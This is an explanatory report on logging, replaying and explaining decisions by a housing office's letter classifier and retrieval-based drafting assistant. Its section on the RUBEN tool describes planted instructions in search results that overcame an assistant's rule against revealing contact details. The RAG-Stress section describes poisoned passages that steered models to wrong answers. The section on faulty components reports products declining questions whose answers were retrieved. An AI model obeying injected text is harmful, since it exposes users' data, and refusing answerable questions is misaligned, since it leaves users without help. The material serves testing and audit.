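Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on new cases, using tabular data on income, reoffending and loans. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, but each anchor covered, on average, only 1.1% to 28.6% of the cases. Their altered cases came from real records, so they probably resembled the new cases more closely than a letter with substituted words resembles another tenant's letter. The results may therefore be too optimistic for text.

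Anchors are least useful for borderline decisions. When a model gave a person a 57% chance of having a high income, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race and occupation. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high. A rule that repeats the entire text always qualifies, but it applies to almost no other text. Two anchors with opposite labels can also apply to the same text.

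An anchor predicts the label, so it depends on the office's threshold as well as the neural network. If the office raised the threshold for letters from 0.60 to 0.75, the tenant's letter, which scored 0.71, would become routine, and its anchor would no longer predict the label correctly. The record of an anchor should therefore include the versions of the network and the threshold, and the method used to alter the text.

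### Inferring a rule from retrieved sources

*RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that infers rules linking the sources in a prompt to what appears in the answer. The user defines a condition to look for in the answer, such as a promise of heaters. The rule "if the prompt includes Winter support 2.1, the draft promises heaters" is valid only if the promise appears with that passage alone, with either of the other two passages added, and with all three.

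RUBEN reports minimal rules, meaning that no smaller set of sources also gives a valid rule. These rules can reveal duplicates that leave-one-out scores miss. If both Repairs 4.2 and the tenants' handbook contain the 24-hour commitment, RUBEN could report one rule for each, showing a reviewer that either source is sufficient. If the model writes "24 hours" with every combination of sources, including none, the minimal rule contains no sources.

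The search starts with all the sources and moves to smaller sets. When a set fails to produce the condition, RUBEN skips all its subsets, because a valid rule must hold whatever other sources are present. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, and in the 2025 tests with GPT-5 mini the search needed about 500 answers on average to find this kind of rule. Rorseth and colleagues consider ten sources a practical limit.

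They also compared the rules with questions that were each supposed to require two sources. The search found almost all the expected rules, but also many unexpected ones that lacked a required source. Some of the other sources contained useful clues, and the models had probably learned some answers in training, so the unexpected rules may still have described the models correctly.

Randomness is a more serious problem for a rule that claims an answer always appears. Suppose the heater promise appears in 65% of drafts whenever Winter support 2.1 is present. With one draft for each of the four combinations, the rule would pass only 18% of the time (0.65⁴). The 2025 tests took up to ten answers per combination and counted the condition as met if at least half of them met it. Under that test, the heater rule would pass about 67% of the time, even though 35% of the drafts lack the promise.

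A result of "no rules found" is weaker evidence than it appears. In a RUBEN demonstration, a financial assistant was instructed not to give out contact details, and the user planted contrary instructions in two search results. With a weaker model, the tool found that the two results together overcame the safeguard. With a stronger model, it found no rules, which Rorseth and colleagues take as a sign that the safeguard worked. But if the answer using all the sources doesn't meet the condition, no rule can be valid and the search stops. The finding may therefore rest on a single answer, and a smaller set of sources could still have exposed the contact details.

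The rules also apply only to the sources, question and instructions used in the test. If a search for another letter adds Repairs 4.7, which covers the offer of a temporary room, the model might suggest the room instead of the heaters, and the rule for Winter support 2.1 would fail. The office would have to run the search again with the new passage to find out.

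## What a usable log entry contains

A reviewer who takes up the tenant's case months later needs one record containing the scores, passages and rules, along with the versions the office was using that day. If the classifier's log, the search log and the officer's edits don't share an identifier, someone has to match them by time, which is guesswork when several letters arrive together.

### A complete entry for the tenant's letter

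The entry below combines the values from the earlier examples. The last column shows when the office must record each field. "Can be checked later" means someone could recalculate the value if the inputs and the model are still available.

| Field | Entry | When to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Case 1047, deployment 31 | At run time |
| Times | 12 January 2026: letter received 09:14:03, label 09:14:05, draft 09:31:20 | At run time |
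| Input | The text the classifier received, held in a restricted store, and its hash | At run time |
| Classifier | Version 7 and its tokeniser | At run time |
| Classifier output | Logit 0.9, probability 0.7109 | At run time; can be checked later |
| Label rule | Letter threshold, version 3: 0.60, met, marked urgent | At run time |
| Search | Query text, embedding model version, cosine similarity, exact search, no filters | At run time |
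| Index snapshot | Housing policies, build of 9 January 2026 | At run time |
| Candidates | Identifier, version and both scores for each passage, such as Repairs 4.2, version 6: 0.81 and 0.93 | At run time; can be checked later |
| Retrieval rule | Reranker cut-off, version 1: 0.50, three passages kept | At run time |
| Assembled prompt | Instructions (version 5), letter and three passages, in full and in order | At run time |
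| Language model | Name requested, name returned, temperature, seed, length limit, software version | At run time |
| Output | Full draft with citations, and the reason the model stopped | At run time |
| Automatic checks | Every sentence has a citation: passed. Every cited passage was in the prompt: passed | At run time; can be checked later |
| Word influence | Integrated gradients, 200 steps, mask-token baseline: "weeks" +0.45, and so on | Later |
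| Passage influence | Removing Winter support 2.1 lowers the log-probability of the heater promise by 3.4 | Later |
| Human changes | 09:36, duty officer: deleted the heater promise because the tenant is under 65; final text | When the officer acts |

The software has to record at run time any value that cannot be reconstructed later, such as which threshold a server had loaded, which build of the index the search used or what the officer was thinking. The logit and the similarity scores can be recalculated from the text and the model, but the office should store them too. They take up little space, and a reviewer needs the original numbers to tell whether a recalculation has reproduced the case.

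An office can usually wait to calculate influence scores until someone asks for them. A service as busy as DWP's letter scanner, which handles about 25,000 documents a day, would need 5 million forward and backward passes a day to run integrated gradients with 200 steps on every document, and nobody would ever contest most of those letters. But calculating the scores requires the model, so if a supplier is about to withdraw it, the office should first calculate scores for any cases still open to complaint.

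The deployment number points to a separate record of what the office had put into service. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose shared identifiers of this kind for models, datasets and deployments. Their records hold the technical settings together with approvals and waivers, including who gave them and on what conditions. They imagine a bank investigating a chatbot's unsuitable mortgage advice. They argue that staff in many organisations today would have to search configuration files, deployment logs and emails to find out which version the customer had used. During a gradual rollout, two letters can go to different versions on the same morning, so the number must identify the deployment that handled this letter.

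A blank field needs an explanation too. If "human changes" is empty, the officer may have approved the draft as it stood or may never have opened it, so the entry should use separate values for "reviewed, no change" and "not reviewed".

### Why the prompt has to be stored whole

An experiment by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, gives the office two reasons to store a prompt's full text, even though storing only its name and a list of its passages would save space. They edited a passage for each of 500 trivia questions so that it supported a particular wrong answer. They then counted how often two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, gave that wrong answer to questions the models had answered correctly without documents.

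One version of the instructions told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The other allowed it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The questions and passages were otherwise identical:

| Model | Wrong answers when it could prefer its own knowledge | Wrong answers when documents came first |
|---|---|---|
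| Llama 3 8B | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.2% | 63.8% |

The order of the passages also mattered, though less consistently. Under the stricter instruction, moving the edited passage from first to last raised Qwen3's rate by 11.6 percentage points. Llama's rose by 3.8 points, which could have been chance. These were small, compressed models answering trivia questions, so the size of these effects may not carry over to the office's assistant. Still, a reviewer who knew only which three passages were in the prompt would not know their order or the instruction used, and either could have changed the draft.

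### Replaying the case

Replay means running the logged case again under the recorded versions and settings to check that it gives the same output. Some steps are much easier to replay than others:

| Step | What the reviewer needs | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stored probability and threshold | The same result |
| Classifier | Text, model and tokeniser | The same label, unless the probability is very close to the threshold |
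| Search | Query, embedding model, index and search settings | Almost the same scores; an approximate search may return different passages |
| Draft | Prompt, language model and all its settings | Possibly different wording |
| Automatic checks | Stored draft and the code for the checks | The same result |

A reviewer should compare the values at each step as well as the final label. A letter with a probability of 0.71 is labelled urgent whether the threshold is 0.60 or 0.70, so a matching label doesn't prove that the log contains the right threshold.

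**Changed documents.** If the office rewrites Repairs 4.2 in March and changes its target to 48 hours, a replay that searches the current policies will produce a draft with the new target. The reviewer might then wrongly conclude that the model had invented the original figure. If the entry contains the full prompt, the reviewer can skip the search and give the model exactly the passages it received in January. To investigate the search itself, the reviewer needs the old index. The office has only 2,000 passages, so it can keep every version of each one and a list of the versions in each build of the index.

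If the office uses a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier can replace or withdraw it. The reviewer would then know the model's exact name from the log but might not be able to run it. Running the prompt on another model could show that Winter support 2.1 is easy to misread, but not that the original model misread it. An office that needs to replay prompts for several years could negotiate continued access with its supplier, or use an open model and keep a copy of its files.

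**Sampling.** A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If each token in an 80-token draft had a probability of 0.97, the chance of generating the same draft again is 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%. Getting a different draft therefore doesn't show that the log is faulty. The reviewer can instead calculate the probability of the stored draft, or generate 20 drafts and count how many include a promise of heaters.

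Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of sampling on overall results by running six systems with five different seeds at a temperature of 0.7. The rate at which a system adopted the planted wrong answers varied little across the seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. That is reassuring for someone auditing a system's error rate, but it doesn't measure how often the answer to an individual question changed, which matters when a tenant complains about a single draft.

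**Numerical differences.** Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, removes the random choice but does not guarantee the same text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split large sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many requests the machine is handling. The differences are tiny, but if "24" and "one" are almost equally likely after "within", they can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

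### The execution record of RAG-Stress

Researchers rarely specify exactly what a later reader could reconstruct from their published experiments. Zhou and colleagues do so for their 500-question test, but not for their main comparison of fifteen systems. In the test, both models answered every question once without documents and 12 times with them, which took 6,500 requests per model and 13,000 in total.

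| Item | Saved? | What a reviewer can do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the models | Yes | Read the instructions, question and passages |
| Raw answers, linked to their requests | Yes | Score every answer again without running a model |
| Question identifiers and token counts | Yes | Check that no request is missing |
| Fingerprints of the model and tokeniser files | Yes | Confirm that a copy of the model is the same one |
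| Hash of the code that ran the model | Llama only | Confirm the code for one model but not the other |
| Token identifiers of the final prompt | No | Cannot confirm exactly what entered the model |
| Reason each answer stopped | No | Cannot always tell a complete answer from a cut-off one |

The record also lists the software versions, the seed, the use of greedy decoding, and the limits of 20 tokens for an answer and 1,536 for a prompt. It states that both models were compressed to four bits per weight. A copy with more precise weights could give different answers.

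Before a model receives messages, software inserts them into a template, which adds markers for the instructions and the user's turn, and then converts the result into numbered tokens. The missing token identifiers matter because a new version of the template can change the model's input while the saved messages stay the same. Zhou and colleagues provide a program for reconstructing the prompts, which requests a template setting that turns off extended reasoning where the model supports it. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the original run used the same form.

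The missing stop reasons affect fewer cases. Five of Llama's answers and 18 of Qwen3's reached the 20-token limit. Those 23 answers may have been incomplete, and the saved text may not be enough to tell whether they were. In the housing office, a draft that stopped at its length limit could lose a final sentence such as "This offer applies only to tenants aged 65 or over."

With this record, a reader can check the scoring without access to either model. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this check from generating the answers again and from checking that each edited passage supports the wrong answer. Their files have fields for a person's judgement of the edits in this test, but nobody has filled them in.

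### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

An office that buys its assistant from a supplier is more likely to get standard fields than a record designed for housing complaints. OpenTelemetry has a separate record type for retrieval, which can hold the query, the documents found and an identifier for the document store. Each document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. The query and the documents are opt-in, like the text of prompts and outputs, so the default record of a search may contain no passages or scores.

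The OpenTelemetry fields cover some parts of the tenant's entry much better than others:

| Part of the entry | Fields defined | What the office would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Document identifier and score | Type of score, passage version, reranker score |
| Document store | Identifier of the data source | Version of the index |
| Prompt | Prompt name, instructions and messages | Template version, token identifiers |
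| Language model | Names requested and returned, temperature, seed | Version of the software that ran it |
| Output | Text and reason for stopping | Later edits by staff |
| Automatic checks | Name, score, label and explanation | Version of the check |
| Decision rules | None | Rule, version, input values, result and action |
| Influence scores | None | Scores, method and settings |

The field for the reason a model stopped would have filled one of the gaps in the RAG-Stress record. But the single score field can't hold both the similarity score and the reranker score, and another team's software might record either one there. The required properties are only a minimum, so the office can add its own fields for the score type and passage version.

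The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company's history of the conventions, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, and the retrieval record arrived only in version 1.40. OpenTelemetry advises that software built on version 1.36 or earlier keep producing the old fields unless the user opts in to the new ones. Two of the office's programs could therefore use different names for the same information, and a search of old logs would have to include both.

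Greptime reported that, as of May 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", meaning they were not yet stable. According to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, the project has since transferred them to a separate repository and stopped maintaining the old page. TrueFoundry, which sells tools for running AI systems, reports that they are still marked "Development" in the new repository. An office that adopts the fields now should record the version of the conventions in every entry.

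### Making changes to the log detectable

If the office loses a complaint because of the heater promise, someone might be tempted to alter the stored draft. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the data gives a completely different code. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, whose codes are usually written as 64 characters. In their demonstration software, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

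hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. With invented hashes shortened to four characters, the office's log might contain:

| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Letter marked urgent at a threshold of 0.60 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2. Draft promises two heaters | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3. Officer deletes the heater promise | b902 | 41da |

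Suppose someone deletes the heater promise from entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, e6f3 instead of b902. If the person also replaces the stored hash with e6f3, the new hash doesn't match the previous hash recorded in entry 3. The checking program recalculates the whole chain, then reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch is.

Someone who can rewrite the whole file can get around this by recalculating every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection. If the office sends its latest hash to an independent body every evening, rewriting an earlier entry will produce a final hash that doesn't match the independent copy.

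An auditor also needs an outside record of the log's length or last hash to detect entries missing from the end. If someone removes entry 3 from a three-entry log, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues state that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the auditor has that outside record.

Hash chaining protects an entry only after the software writes it. If a fault records the threshold as 0.60 when the software used 0.70, the chain will preserve the error. Chaining also can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. The three entries above show that the draft came before the officer's deletion, but the evidence linking the heater promise to Winter support 2.1 comes from the ablation test.

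### Privacy and retention

The complete entry records a child's illness, a family's living conditions and an officer's decisions at work. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata to raw text. Their demonstration software stores hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview that it can redact by default.

A hash alone can't support a review of the tenant's case, because nobody can turn it back into her letter. If she produces a copy, the office can check it against the hash, but only identical text will match. If the office's scanner read "rung" as "rang", the hash of the text that the classifier received will differ from the hash of her copy, and comparing the two hashes won't show that only one letter differs.

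Hashing does not make personal data anonymous. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all in moments and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the office keeps that value secret.

Redaction can also interfere with replay. If the housing office redacts the letter after the run, rather than before it as DWP does, the stored text differs from what the classifier processed. Masking "my baby is ill" lowered the logit from 0.9 to 0.7 in an earlier test. A reviewer who replayed the letter without those words would get a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.71, and might suspect a fault in the model or the log. The entry should therefore state what the office removed and whether it did so before or after the run.

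Ojewale and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two needs: the general log holds hashes and redacted summaries, and points to fuller records with stricter access. The office could divide the tenant's entry like this:

| Part of the entry | Who can read it | When the office deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, prompt, draft and final reply | Complaints staff and appointed auditors | 15 months after the case, or when a complaint ends |
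| Scores, passage identifiers and rule results | Staff who maintain the system | After three years |
| Hashes, times and version numbers | Auditors | After six years |

Keeping the letter in a separate store also lets the office delete its text and the random value used to hash it without breaking the hash chain, because the chained entry doesn't contain the letter itself. The remaining parts can still be personal data because the case number leads back to the tenant.

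The right retention period depends on how long people have to complain. If tenants have 12 months and the office deletes prompts after six, it will destroy the evidence before some complaints arrive. If it keeps everything indefinitely, it will accumulate private letters that someone could steal or misuse. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not be used to surveil workers or users, and they propose recording access to the log as well. Recording each time someone opens a letter would help the office detect staff who had no reason to read it.

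### What European law requires

If the housing office were in the European Union, its duties would depend partly on whether its classifier counted as high-risk under the AI Act of 2024. Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, and the Act's preamble gives housing assistance as an example. A classifier that decided who qualified for emergency repairs might well count as high-risk, while one that only put letters in order for an officer to read might not.

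Five articles bear on the log of a high-risk system:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | A system that can automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that help the user interpret outputs and, where relevant, collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
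| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Keeping the automatic logs it controls for the same minimum period |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those fields include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The right in Article 86 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

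Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The postponed rules include Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter but also concerns only high-risk systems.

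The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data.

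The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

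The housing office could give the tenant an explanation of this kind by editing her letter and classifying it again. When the reviewer replaced "for three weeks" with "since this morning", the probability fell to 0.35 and the letter became routine. The office could then tell her that the length of the wait had decided the label. This test requires the original text, the classifier and the threshold, so keeping those is more useful here than storing a list of word scores.

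The judgment concerns decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. It might not cover the office's letters, because the duty officer is involved. However, in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. If the officer always followed the classifier's label, their involvement would therefore do little to prevent the rule from applying.

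Neither these articles nor the judgment requires word-level influence scores or similarity scores for passages. An office could use either kind of score in an explanation, but the explanation would still have to be understandable and accurate.

Technical standards may eventually specify more of the log's contents. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was a final draft in June 2026. prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, so a supplier's claim to follow either draft would not give it that presumption.

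## What reviewers gain from these records

A complaints officer reading the tenant's entry must decide whether the office handled one letter correctly. The team that runs the assistant wants to know which component produced the heater promise, and an auditor wants to know how often such promises reach tenants. Most experiments with human reviewers concern the officer's task. In these experiments, people who see highlighted words typically do little better than people who don't. The evidence on finding faulty components and auditing many cases comes mainly from researchers who examined logs themselves.

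### Word highlights and single decisions

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help. About half of the studies gave people an explanation of the AI's output, and on average the explanations did not significantly improve their decisions. The effect could still differ greatly between tasks.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments on text. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The reanalysis compares people who had an explanation with people who had only the text and the classifier's output:

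| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | All within −1 to +2 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | All within −3 to +1 |

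None of the four kinds of explanation made much difference. They were reasons for the more likely label, reasons for both labels, a display that switched between those two, and explanations by experts.

Random highlights helped nearly as much as LIME's, so much of the 10-point gain may have had nothing to do with which words LIME chose. Perhaps any highlighting made the classifier look more competent, so people followed its predictions more often. That would raise their accuracy if the classifier was better at the task than they were, but it would also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. If the housing office tests highlights with its officers, one group should get random ones for comparison.

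### When an explanation can add information

Guo and colleagues consider an ideal decision maker who knows exactly how every feature of a text relates to the right answer. Word scores can't help this person, because software calculates them from the text and the model's prediction, so they add no information about the answer beyond what those two contain. Real people overlook some of the information they have, and an explanation can help them use it. How much it can help depends on how much they overlook.

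Suppose R(·) is the best average accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in the brackets. Three differences then matter:

- R(text) − R(nothing) is the most that reading the text could add.
- R(text) − R(human decision) is the part of this that people miss when they work without the explanation.
- R(human decision, explanation) − R(human decision) is the part that the explanation could supply by itself.

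For example, an officer sorts 100 letters without help, and 50 of them are urgent. She correctly identifies 40 urgent letters and 45 routine ones, so her accuracy is 85%. She has labelled 55 letters routine, 10 of them wrongly. Suppose the classifier's scores rank "weeks" first in 8 of those 55 letters. If 6 of the 8 are urgent, someone who knew this pattern could relabel all 8 as urgent, correcting 6 labels and making 2 wrong. The scores could therefore raise her accuracy by up to 4 percentage points. If only 2 of the 8 are urgent, relabelling them would lower her accuracy, so the scores add nothing to her own judgment.

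People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of what the text made possible. LIME's highlights and the similar reviews could each have supplied roughly 26% to 39% of the rest. In the sentiment task, by contrast, most of the explanations added almost nothing to people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues argue that this calculation would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the experiment.

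However, they did the calculation afterwards and on only two experiments. They also had to group similar texts to estimate R(text), because almost every review is unique and, without grouping, each text would seem to predict its answer perfectly. A different grouping could give a different ceiling. Still, the housing office could do a rough version before paying for a new screen, using a few hundred letters with agreed labels and the officers' unaided decisions. If officers already label nearly all the letters correctly, highlights can add little.

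### Highlights for contract reviewers

In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) looked for a more realistic test among 53 datasets used in research on explanations. They found only four that combined a real use, realistic texts, some difficulty for people and more than trivial consequences. They chose one in which the reader decides whether a statement follows from a non-disclosure agreement, contradicts it or does neither.

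The participants had degrees in administration or law and worked in legal roles. Each of the five versions of the study had 35 to 40 participants, who each judged up to six statements and had seven minutes per statement. The classifier's prediction was hidden at first so that participants would read the agreement. In the versions with explanations, participants made a first decision, saw the explanation and decided again.

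| What participants had | Correct when the classifier was right | Correct when it was wrong | F1 points behind the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| Also an invented job role and work record, and a "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| Also feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| All of these and word highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
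| All of these and influential training examples, but no highlights on the agreement | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

The fair comparison for the highlights is with feedback alone. With highlights, people accepted correct predictions slightly more often and seem to have rejected wrong ones much less often, but the second difference rests on very few answers. The study collected 1,108 answers, about 220 per version, and the classifier was wrong on 11.3% of its test cases. Each version therefore had only about 25 wrong predictions, so a gap of 12 percentage points amounts to about three answers.

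The highlights did not appear to help people catch errors. When the classifier and a participant were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. The classifier's confidence scores didn't help either, because Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found no correlation between them and accuracy. In every version, the classifier alone did better than people using it under time pressure.

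### Explanations that people prefer

A reviewer may like an explanation even if it doesn't improve their decisions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared word highlights with short written reasons for labelling a product review fake or genuine. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long or pushy ones. The researchers put these cues into a prompt, and ChatGPT 5.0 classified each review and explained the result in those terms.

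In the main study, 166 people compared both kinds of explanation for each of six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), their ratings averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so the separate questions probably measured one general preference.

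This preference is weak evidence about the value of either record. ChatGPT wrote the reasons, while the highlights came from a different classifier, so the two explanations did not describe the same model. Naveed and colleagues prompted ChatGPT for reasons that people find natural, without trying to reproduce how either model worked. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so no participant had to judge a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. The researchers measured neither accuracy nor reliance, and they acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness.

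The participants' comments are more useful. Many found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside each highlighted word explaining why it was relevant. Some wanted both formats together.

A note explaining a word's influence would be especially helpful when that influence is real but looks wrong. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes a classifier of Amazon reviews that counted "problems" as positive and "fit" as negative. "Fit" counted as negative because customers expect a car part to fit, so they mention it mainly when it doesn't.

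Qu and colleagues gave 300 people different combinations of three aids for understanding a word's influence: a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive or negative, a selection of those reviews, and a list of common phrases containing the word. For "minutes", the phrases included "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes". With the pie chart alone, people could tell whether the word counted as positive or negative, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They did best with the chart and either the reviews or the phrases.

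The housing office's web classifier also has an odd weight, because "please" lowers a message's logit by 0.2. A reviewer who suspects that the office penalises politeness could check past messages. These might show that tenants mostly write "please" when they ask for a form and leave it out when they report a leak. That would explain how the classifier learned the weight, but the office would still have to decide whether politeness should affect a tenant's place in the queue. The explanation also has to be true of new messages, because an odd weight can come from an accident in the training data. Qu and colleagues deliberately studied associations that held up on unseen reviews.

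### Checking an answer against its source

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations rarely improve decisions because most don't let a person verify the AI's recommendation. In the heater example, if the screen shows Winter support 2.1 beside the draft, the officer can see within seconds that the heaters are for tenants aged 65 or over. Perfectly faithful influence scores would show her that the promise of heaters came from this passage, but she would still have to read it to find the mistake.

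The follow-up to the contract study gives this argument some support. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues told 43 participants that the classifier had probably mislabelled the statements they were about to judge, and gave them either highlights or influential examples. On average, participants rated the effect of the explanations between slight and moderate. When they described how highlights had helped, they most often said the highlights led them to the relevant part of the agreement. The classifier had often identified the right clause but still mislabelled the statement. The highlights were useful as a search tool, and the researchers suggest comparing them with a much simpler method that highlights the words shared by the statement and the agreement.

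Verification also depends on reliable labels. Participants in the follow-up had an F1 of only 34.2 against the official labels. One of the researchers checked 29 of their answers and changed 11 labels, which raised F1 on those cases from 34.9 to 79.4. The researcher changed a label only when agreeing with the participant, so the check could hardly have lowered the participants' score. Even so, the cases that a model gets "wrong" may include many that are mislabeled.

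None of these experiments compared people given cited passages with people given none, so their support for Fok and Weld is indirect. The argument also has a practical limit, because an officer who checks the draft against Repairs 4.2 will confirm the 24-hour visit but won't discover that Repairs 4.7 entitled the family to a temporary room. However, even an unfaithful citation can lead the officer to the passage she needs.

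Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without allowing verification. They point out that even a general summary of a model's accuracy can improve decisions. Suppose the officer reads that the classifier is often wrong about handwritten letters. She still wouldn't know whether this letter is urgent, but she might decide to trust her own reading.

The case for influence scores is strongest when reviewers have no source that could settle the question. Nobody can look up whether a stranger's hotel review is honest, and LIME's highlights did raise accuracy on that task, although the results with random highlights leave the reason uncertain. Similarly, reviewers can't consult a housing policy to find out whether the classifier has learned to react to an advice charity's letterhead, but a list of influential words can raise the suspicion. The office therefore has good reason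 to show passages beside every draft, but much less reason to show word scores beside every letter.

### Finding the faulty component

A wrong or missing answer can come from the search, the language model or a rule about when to decline, and each needs a different repair. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used retrieval logs to tell these apart in commercial products. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they tested. When a product failed on a question with a known answer, they checked whether the retrieved text contained that answer:

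| Answer in the retrieved text? | What the product did | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| No | Declined or answered wrongly | Search, index or filters |
| Yes | Answered wrongly | Language model or prompt |
| Yes | Declined | Abstention rule or instructions |

In about a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures in pilot runs, the product declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. A table of scores would have shown only that the product had not answered, so a developer might have tried to improve the search, which was already working.

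The exact share is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the same third includes wrong answers as well as abstentions, and Do Rosario and colleagues give no counts for the pilot. The pilot does show that this kind of failure occurs and that the retrieved text can reveal it.

Their main test, in August 2026, suggests a different balance. Three products answered 1,000 factual questions three times each from the same documents. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times when the documents contained the answer. In 258 of those cases it returned no citations, which suggests the search failed. In the other 31 it returned citations but still declined. Some of those 31 could be search failures too, because the researchers knew only whether the product had returned sources, not whether the sources contained the answer. The housing office would face the same uncertainty if it logged the number of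 passages but not their text.

CustomGPT.ai attached sources to 98% of its 64 wrong answers, and Gemini attached them to all 70 of its own. A reviewer who trusted any answer with a source would have missed nearly all of these errors. OpenAI's product returned no comparable information, so the researchers could count its errors but could not trace them to a component. An office choosing a supplier can check whether a product returns this information before signing a contract.

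The documents also lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, so a product that was supposed to rely on the documents should have declined to answer these. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 attempts, CustomGPT.ai's product in 9 and OpenAI's in 12. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. Someone who saw only the answers would count those 33 as successes. There may be no public information about an office's own policies for a model to learn, so a product that answers anyway could invent rules. Do Rosario and colleagues expect this but did not test it. The housing office could test it by asking its assistant about a support scheme that doesn't exist.

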